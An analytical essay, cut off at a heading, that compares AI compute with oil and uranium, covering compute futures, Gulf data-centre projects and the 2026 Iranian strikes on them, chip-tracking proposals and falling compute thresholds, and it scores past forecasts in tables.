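Crude oil varies too, and traders price other grades at a premium or discount to a benchmark such as Brent. This works as long as the prices move together. Suppose a developer rents a large cluster at $3.50 per chip-hour and buys futures on an index at $2.50. If its rent rises by $1 while the index rises by only 20 cents, the futures cover a fifth of the extra cost. Such gaps are likely when most deals are private and new generations of chips keep changing the value of old ones. Private deals also make the index easier to manipulate, since a dominant company might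 move it with a few transactions.

Compute also differs from oil in that nobody can store it. If crude costs $70 today, and storage and interest come to $1 a month, a three-month futures price cannot stay far above $73, because traders would buy oil, store it and sell futures until the gap closed. Nobody can buy an hour of chip time in October and deliver it in January, so the usual pricing rules for commodities do not carry over, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. This need not prevent trading. Electricity is also hard to store, yet American exchanges have listed electricity futures since 1996. Nodal, one of the exchanges now waiting for approval, specialises in them.

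| Forecast | Outcome verdict | Mechanism verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A "digital OPEC" will disrupt countries by controlling compute (illuminem, 2025) | Too vague to judge; no such cartel by December 2026 | Weak: chip-making states have little shared interest in higher prices |
| Investors will buy compute futures (Fink, May 2026) | Not yet due, with no date given | Sound so far: shortages created demand for them |
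| Compute will follow oil from shortage to futures (Geo News, 2026) | Not yet due | Partly right, though electricity is the closer model |

If trading does begin, it may weaken the sellers that people compare with OPEC. New York traders began buying and selling crude futures in 1983, and by 1988 OPEC's members had largely replaced official prices with ones tied to the market. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data compiles the index for CME's contracts, says two businesses renting the same amount of compute may pay very different prices without knowing which got the better deal. A public price would help the business paying more to bargain with its cloud provider, but it would do less to help the provider bargain with Nvidia, which would still be the main seller of the chips.

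## The Gulf states from oil to computing power

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have sold oil for decades and now also want to sell computing power. AI developers are short of electricity, while the two countries have plenty of energy, land and money. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could run AI models on power from local gas or sunlight and send the answers by cable to users in Kenya or India.

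Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin gave the fullest version of this forecast in early 2026, in a CSIS article they wrote when war with Iran looked likely. They made three claims:

- Abundant, cheap energy and light regulation were making the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable" to the growth of AI, and a hub for supplying AI services to the Middle East and Africa.
- Compute would tie the United States to the Gulf, as oil had. American strategy documents had played down the region, partly because the United States now exports more oil than it imports.
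- Iran and its allies could attack data centres, their power supply and undersea cables, as they had attacked refineries and pipelines. In 2019 a drone strike on two Saudi oil plants disrupted nearly half of the country's production.

### The agreements of 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after Washington announced it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. The campus would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), American cloud companies could use it to serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building the campus. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt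 cluster for OpenAI that will cost $30 billion.

Washington attached many conditions. The campus reserves its compute for American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments agreed to tighten checks on who uses it. In return for American chips, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

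The chips came slowly. The May agreement allowed the UAE to buy up to 500,000 advanced chips, but the first licence for Nvidia covered only data centres that American companies would operate, and none of those chips were for G42 (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). In November 2025 Washington approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42, and the same number to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, urged the department to publish these requirements and to set a timetable for deliveries. He estimated that a gigawatt of compute takes roughly 500,000 chips, so each approval covered

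35,000 / 500,000 = 0.07 gigawatts

or 70 megawatts. That is 1.4 percent of the planned Abu Dhabi campus.

In July 2026, the US began allowing the UAE's government and approved companies to buy advanced chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are the only approved Emirati companies, and the law firm Steptoe notes that their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless American officials act. Saudi Arabia has no such arrangement yet.

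### Promised and running capacity

| Project | Promised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 gigawatts | Two buildings finished, for the first 200 megawatts |
| All data centres in Saudi Arabia | 1.5 gigawatts by 2030 | 467 megawatts in the first quarter |
| Humain | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, over 6 by 2034 | Some AMD chips serving customers, other sites under construction or out to tender |

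*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the two Abu Dhabi buildings complete in early December. They have room for 4 percent of the planned capacity and may not yet have working chips in them.

Saudi Arabia's total data centre capacity has grown quickly from 68 megawatts in 2021, according to official figures in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). But that total covers more than 60 facilities, many of which have nothing to do with AI. American data centres used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, an average of roughly 20 gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's entire capacity is about a fortieth of that, so "indispensable" was at best premature.

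Humain has foreign customers lined up. It plans to add 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American company (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Nebius, an AI cloud provider, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, on the Red Sea (Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*). Humain and DataVolt started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts there in September (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)).

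Plentiful energy does not guarantee a quick connection to the grid. IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a promotional article that cites ministry data, argues that Saudi Arabia generates enough electricity for its 2030 target but must first build substations. Transformers alone take two to four years to arrive.

### What the war did

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near an Amazon data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power to its equipment (Fortune (2026)).

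Amazon divides its cloud in the UAE into three "availability zones", kept separate so that a fire or power cut should disable only one. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of them offline. Customers who had spread their systems across two zones could therefore still lose both. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments. The Uptime Institute, cited by Tom's Hardware, described the attack as the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

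At the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta among the companies they would target, and a day later Iran reportedly struck Amazon's Bahrain site again (Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

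According to the same article, a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, the UAE would probably build a network of data centres across the country instead of the single campus it had planned. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground sites, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The first phase was expected to continue at its original site, near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had already attacked.

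Spreading the project across several sites would make it harder to destroy, but each additional site would need its own grid connection, cooling and guards. The project would also be harder to run as a single cluster for training a large model. Serving users, which is the main thing the Gulf states hope to export, is easier to spread across sites.

The war has not stopped investment. Humain told Bloomberg in September that it was still on schedule. But both companies are looking for money abroad, which weakens the argument that the Gulf would supply the capital. Hancock reports that Humain wants to raise $2.5 billion for data centres and is preparing to sell shares to the public, because the Saudi fund that owns it wants its companies to rely less on state money. That pressure on Saudi spending may have little to do with the war.

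### Why the supplier keeps much of the leverage

For much of the twentieth century, Western companies ran the Gulf's oil fields under concessions and paid the host governments a share of the proceeds. Those governments could eventually take over because the oil was in their territory. Saudi Arabia had bought out Aramco's American owners by 1980 and continued to produce oil.

The Gulf's position in compute looks more like the concession era in oil. The Gulf states provide the site, the power and some of the money, while American companies design the chips and sell much of the service. But a government that took over a data centre would get chips that last only a few years, and it would need the US government's permission to replace them.

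As in China's case, an American cut-off of chip supplies would mainly limit growth, and most of G42's planned capacity has no chips yet. American operators could also withdraw their models and technical support, whereas an oil customer has no similar control over a producer's wells.

The UAE's concessions are good evidence that the United States had more bargaining power. G42 has given up its AI ties with China and promised to match in the United States whatever it builds at home (G42 (2025)). Its executives have also held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Soliman told Hancock that G42 and Humain hope to keep their access to chips through outside capital and perhaps American ownership. G42 may have to bring in foreign owners, whom oil-producing states spent decades trying to remove from their main industry.

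### What the host can bargain with

Yacoubian and Zabin would reply that chips are useless without electricity. They expected data centres' share of American electricity to triple between 2023 and 2028, and American developers already face slow permits and overloaded grids. A host with spare power can ask for favourable terms from a developer that has chips but no electricity to run them.

A rough calculation shows that this argument depends on how soon the power is available, more than on how cheap it is. A one-gigawatt cluster running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If the Gulf charged 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and an American utility charged 10, the developer would save about $440 million a year. But Stargate UAE costs $30 billion, or $6 billion a year over an assumed life of five years. Halving the electricity price would therefore reduce the yearly cost by only about 6 percent:

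0.44 / (6 + 0.88) ≈ 0.06

A year's delay in connecting the same equipment would waste up to $6 billion, so a host that could connect a cluster a year sooner would have far more to offer than one that was only cheaper.

This gives the Gulf bargaining power while electricity is scarce elsewhere, but that power has limits. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so the UAE will have to build a lot of new generating capacity too. Other countries can also compete to be hosts, since many more have spare energy than can make advanced chips. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* proposes American-backed clusters in the Caucasus, with help from Azerbaijan's energy companies, and in Southeast Asia.

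Gulf governments could also threaten to buy from China, which Yacoubian and Zabin call a viable alternative. They note that China offers less advanced chips but does not tightly restrict their export. The threat may have helped persuade Washington to sell. But Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet demand at home, so they probably could not supply several gigawatts of data centres in the Gulf.

### Scoring the warning and the forecasts

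| Forecast | Outcome verdict | Mechanism verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Iran or its allies could attack Gulf data centres | Happened, from 1 March 2026 | Partly right: Iran seems to have attacked them mainly as American assets |
| The Gulf will export compute as it exports oil | Not yet due, with no date given | Partly right so far: available power attracts customers, but Washington controls the supply of chips |
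| Compute will tie the United States to the Gulf, as oil did | Partly happened | Doubtful: war and investment explain much of the closer relationship |

Yacoubian and Zabin warned only that data centres "could" be attacked, so a peaceful spring would not have proved them wrong. Since a war already looked likely, it was also fairly easy to predict attacks on infrastructure of some kind. They still deserve credit for naming data centres, which no military was known to have attacked on this scale before.

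Their comparison with refineries was less accurate about the purpose and effects of the attacks. Iranian state media said that Iran targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military (torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026)). The 2019 strike on Saudi oil plants reduced the world's oil supply, while the March attacks mainly hurt businesses and bank customers in the Gulf. Amazon could help customers move to its data centres in other regions, so losing a few buildings did not cause a worldwide shortage of compute. An attack could do more damage abroad if the Gulf eventually has several gigawatts of data centre capacity that foreign developers rely on.

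Peng Xiao, who runs G42, still described AI services in October 2026 as a possible export business for the UAE (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026)). Some early deals are closer to renting out property, because an American company brings its own customers and pays for space and power. This could be profitable, but it would not let the UAE decide who gets compute the way Saudi Arabia can decide who gets its oil. Humain's target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 will be the first good test of scale.

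The United States and the UAE became closer in 2026. But Freifeld reports that when the Commerce Department eased its chip controls in July, it cited the two countries' long cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" in the war, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. This suggests that military and financial ties helped the UAE get chips, rather than compute drawing Washington back to the Gulf. But American companies now have expensive equipment within range of Iranian drones, and they may press Washington to defend it. If American forces stayed in the region mainly to protect data centres, that would be much stronger evidence for the comparison with oil.

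## AI chips as uranium

When Washington let the UAE and Saudi Arabia buy advanced chips, it required them to keep the chips secure and report on them. Governments that export nuclear fuel and equipment have set similar conditions since the 1950s, and many people who worry about dangerous AI want chips treated the same way. Comparing chips to uranium leads to different forecasts than comparing them to oil, because a state can impose an oil embargo alone, while nuclear controls work best when rivals agree to let inspectors count the same material.

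### From ore to bomb and from chip to model

The most careful version of the comparison is in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. Once the ore is mined and milled, enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors, or about 90 percent for a weapon. The appendix compares making chips to mining uranium, and training a model to enriching it. Models below some level of ability correspond to reactor fuel, and those above it to weapons material. Training and enrichment are both slow and expensive, and officials can measure both.

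According to a footnote, the match is inexact. An enrichment plant changes the uranium that passes through it, whereas chips stay in place while data passes through them. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that separates uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. This affects which part of nuclear history is relevant, since governments tried to control ore first and centrifuges later.

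Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of governments that coordinates nuclear export rules, restricts many kinds of equipment with civilian uses, and each kind has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them with radiation monitors, and inspectors cannot use radiation to check what an owner has declared. The paper also acknowledges that enriched uranium has far fewer uses than a capable model, and that nuclear history has no obvious parallel to publishing a model's weights.

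### Policies built on the comparison

Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the paper, proposed "Chips for Peace" in 2024. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control over the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

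Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an AI agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as an example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggests that only countries that take part in the regulation should get the newest chips.

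In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to handle advanced chips much as they handle fissile material, by licensing sales, recording where each chip is and checking that it stays there. They also rely on deterrence, expecting states to threaten sabotage against any rival that tries to gain overwhelming superiority through AI.

Like many of the works in Hatz's review of nuclear comparisons, these are proposals without dates. But they depend on three testable claims: that officials can count and trace chips, that limiting chips will delay a rival by years, and that rival states will accept inspection.

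### Groves and the supply of ore

The United States tried to gain control of the world's uranium before it had tested an atomic bomb. Major General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had geologists survey deposits around the world, and in June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy the ore. The richest ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. By the end of 1945, Groves reported that the Trust controlled about 97 percent of the world's uranium output.

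In May 1945 Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, had estimated the previous September that any country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Bush and Conant had reasoned from how quickly capable people can repeat something they know is possible. Groves relied heavily on the scarcity of ore, along with a low opinion of Soviet industry. The 97 percent figure was a share of current output, which was a poor guide to how much ore a determined government could find. Few people had wanted uranium before the war, so few had looked for it. Soviet troops seized about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and Soviet managers then worked deposits in East Germany, Czechoslovakia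 and Central Asia that a commercial company might have rejected as too poor. Spies inside the Manhattan Project also saved Soviet scientists time, so ore was only part of the reason Groves was wrong.

TSMC's and ASML's market shares also measure current output. But an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine is much harder to build than a mine, and China still has no working equivalent more than seven years after the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping one there. A forecaster who expected the chip monopolies to collapse as fast as the Trust's would probably have been wrong.

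### Kemp and the spread of centrifuges

Once ore proved plentiful, enrichment became the main obstacle to a uranium bomb, and governments restricted the export of centrifuges and their parts. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, assessed how well this worked in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) by reviewing the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. He concluded that even a developing country could now build simple centrifuges with modest resources and little foreign help. A small plant also uses little electricity and can fit in an ordinary building, so other governments may not notice it.

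If so, export controls cannot be the main reason only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Many more could probably have built them and chose not to. Kemp argued that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb, because denying them technology would become less effective. Sastry and colleagues cite Kemp for the narrower point that having a weapon's design is often not enough to build one.

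Large data centres are easier to find than centrifuge plants. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips may draw more than 100 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible from the air. Old equipment may also be less useful in AI than in uranium enrichment. A centrifuge of 1960s design makes the same weapons-grade uranium as a modern one, only more slowly, so a country that wants a bomb does not need the latest model. In AI, a rival with old chips falls behind a leader that keeps buying new ones. But if controls aim to keep everyone below a fixed level of dangerous capability, old chips may eventually be enough to reach it, as old centrifuges were for a bomb.

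### Three objections and Huang's

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, make the best-known case against the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Critics of the uranium analogy first point out that AI has more general uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and the most politically important use of fission is the bomb. AI is useful in almost every industry, and most of its military uses are not weapons. Supporters of controls can reply that they want to restrict only the largest clusters, but officials would still have to decide which uses of the same chips are harmless, as the November rule's exemption for recommender systems shows. Uranium is much easier to judge, because inspectors can measure its enrichment, and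 90 percent is weapons grade.

Their second objection is that AI has no excludable input equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. They concede that chips come closest, but point to smuggling and expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. This is persuasive about chips but overstates how excludable uranium is. Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, which is close to what Groves believed. Both chips and uranium are excludable only to a degree. States have found ways around nuclear controls, but the controls still made a bomb slower and riskier to build.

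The third objection is that even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas a slightly worse AI model is only slightly less useful. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might change this, but call it ambiguous and unproven. Some abilities already seem to matter much more once a model passes a certain threshold. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, one of the company's models found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system. A state that got such a model first could do a lot of harm before others patched their systems, but the advantage would last only until then, so it would still fall some way short of a nuclear monopoly.

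Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects the comparison more bluntly. He argues that, unlike atomic bombs, Nvidia's processors already belong to vast numbers of people, who use them for games, science and medicine. This is a fair reply to anyone who equates chips with weapons, but Sastry and colleagues compare chips with the equipment that makes weapons material, and they would leave small-scale computing unregulated. Their position depends on a clear gap in capability between a gamer's graphics card and a cluster that can train a dangerous model, and better algorithms are narrowing that gap.

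### Tracking chips in late 2026

No American law yet requires exported AI chips to report their location. The leading proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It is the third of the measures that McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that all three measures were candidates for the annual defence bill.

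The toughest method under discussion uses a signal, or ping. A server at a known place contacts the chip, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). Since nothing travels faster than light, the delay *t* limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = *c* × *t* / 2

Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip might be far away or the network might be congested. Timing also doesn't show who is using the chip. A data centre in Malaysia would pass the test even if it rented its chips to a Chinese company. Inspectors of enriched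 uranium don't have this problem, because nobody can use the uranium from another country.

Nvidia already has much of the technology needed to verify where its chips are. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia then described a program that helps customers manage large numbers of chips and can also report the chips' locations. Customers choose whether to install it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*), and smugglers presumably would not.

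The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

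The best independent assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They judge a ping system feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and recommend physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They think the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warn that its serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

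The bill is weaker than the nuclear comparison suggests. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) examines the version a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and it could choose "periodic" audits instead of pings. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors give short notice. The requirement would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would do little about chips smugglers have already taken to China.

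### A threshold that keeps falling

Counting chips helps only if officials know what number is too many. For uranium, the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs several times less, but the physics of the chain reaction sets a minimum, and the amount needed does not shrink every year.

AI regulators have taken the number of operations in a model's training as their equivalent measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two main examples: 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. These thresholds are a proxy for a model's ability, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

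Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this by placing many different tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models from different years. Their estimate is that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports it. At that rate, what took 10^26 operations takes, two years later,

10^26 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60 times. The table converts these rates into numbers of chips, assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum, and that the developer trains for 90 days.

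| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

An inspector could miss 900 chips, which would fit in a modest building, much more easily than 32,000. The November rule's limit of about 760 H100s looks strict now, but at the sixfold rate, a little over two years from now it would allow a run equivalent to today's 10^26. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough.

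There is good reason to doubt the most extreme figures, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements help much more at large scale than at small scale. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 6,930-fold, but only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. A group with nine chips would therefore benefit much less from new algorithms than a leading developer. A group with 900 would probably benefit more than one with nine, though nobody has shown how much.

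Measuring training compute also misses other ways to improve a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. A developer can also let a finished model spend longer on each answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold rule imposes obligations on this practice.

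Some supporters of thresholds expected them to rise instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommended raising the 10^26 line over time so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. The largest training runs were growing fast, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Both concerns are reasonable, because a fixed line can cover more and more ordinary models from big spenders while missing a dangerous one from an efficient developer. Uranium regulators do not face this choice between raising and lowering a threshold.

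### What Anthropic disclosed

The problem became more urgent on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published details of how the company trains its Claude models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories slow down at agreed points, measured partly by how well a model predicts text. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*).

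A regulator who relied on the 10^26 FLOP threshold would therefore have missed some of the most capable models. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it accepted that threshold as a starting point but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. In June 2026 it proposed 10^25 instead, and only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other companies because it believes it trains models more efficiently (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

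If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, they would offset a tenfold cut in the compute threshold in about 15 months. The revenue test may remain useful longer, since a company that sells a leading model will probably stay large. But it would miss a secret government project, which a treaty would most need to detect.

The disclosure quickly led to a debate about such treaties on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In the opening post, backslashN called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. One plan would have made new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's claim covers most of its models, not all, and that the strongest probably took more than 10^26. That is a good reason not to treat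 every threshold as obsolete, but it is a weaker defence of any particular number, because the right number depends on how much compute a dangerous ability requires, which nobody knows.

The people drafting treaties disagree about how much computing power should trigger restrictions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four set thresholds, and they would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of a thousand. The strictest would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s.

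### Whether rivals will accept inspection

Nuclear inspection took decades to develop. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the Soviet Union refused. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. For the next two decades inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered how much Iraq had hidden, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted an agreement that gave inspectors wider access. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these rules grew out of crises and remain a patchwork.

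AI has nothing comparable yet. Most existing checks are conditions that Washington sets for buyers, as in the Gulf. As far as is publicly known, the United States and China had not agreed by early December 2026 to inspect each other's AI chips. Beijing denounced the three American chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It would be hard to persuade China to accept a tracking system that began as a way to deny it chips.

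Even a willing country would be difficult to check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what they use their chips for and let auditors verify the logs. They argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of its compute, a company with 500,000 H100s could hide the work of 30,000, almost enough for the 10^26 run in the table. Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty at large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

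| Forecast | Outcome verdict | Mechanism verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb (Groves, 1945) | Did not happen | Failed largely because uranium ore was more common than Groves thought |
| Officials will be able to count and trace AI chips | Partly happened: methods exist, but no American law requires them | Partly right: having few makers helps, but chips give off no radiation and people can use them remotely |
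| Limiting chips will delay rivals by many years | Did not happen by December 2026 | Failed mainly because better algorithms reduce the compute needed |
| Rival states will agree to inspection | Not yet due, with no date given | None to judge yet |

The last three forecasts follow from the comparison, but few of its supporters stated them so firmly. Sastry and colleagues, for example, wrote that controls on compute may influence when an ability spreads, but not whether it does.

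A rough calculation shows why the delay is short. If a rival has the same algorithms but only a fraction 1/*k* of the leader's compute, and efficiency improves *r* times a year, the rival reaches the leader's present level after

ln *k* / ln *r* years

According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the United States had about five times as much known compute as China. With *k* = 5 and *r* = 6, the delay is about 11 months, close to the six to nine months that American senators cited in November 2026. The match is partly luck, since Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and do not learn every American method at once. To hold a rival back for ten years at that rate, the leader would need about 60 million times as much compute. If the leader kept its algorithms secret, a much smaller compute advantage would produce the same delay, so guarding algorithms may hold a rival back longer than guarding chips.

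## The spread of AI models, compared with the spread of nuclear weapons

Keeping algorithms secret works only until somebody leaks, rediscovers or publishes them. To predict how long that takes, forecasters have compared AI with nuclear weapons and with software and electricity. Nuclear weapons have reached only nine countries in about 80 years. If AI models spread like that, a few companies and governments would keep the most capable ones to themselves for years. Software and electricity spread much further, and the countries that used them well often gained more than the countries that invented them.

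### The forecasts of 2023 to 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI to nuclear weapons at length in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He recalled that Leo Szilard had persuaded Enrico Fermi to keep a measurement of graphite secret during the Second World War, while German physicists made an error in their own measurement and chose a slower route to a reactor. AI companies had likewise stopped publishing their main ideas, so Aschenbrenner expected open-source developers to find it much harder to compete. He also warned that the companies guarded their secrets too poorly to keep them from China.

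Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in May 2024 that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. By December he was saying that China had caught up remarkably in six months. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He said the United States and China would both have it if China could get millions of chips. Otherwise, he said, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time.

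Others reasoned by analogy with software. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, the Google engineer Luke Sernau wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting defence against free models. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta compared the company's open Llama models with Linux, which anyone may copy and which had displaced proprietary versions of Unix. He expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

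Horowitz and Kahn, critics of the uranium comparison, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2025 that export controls only delay the spread of a general-purpose technology, and that expertise slightly behind the best was already spreading quickly.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

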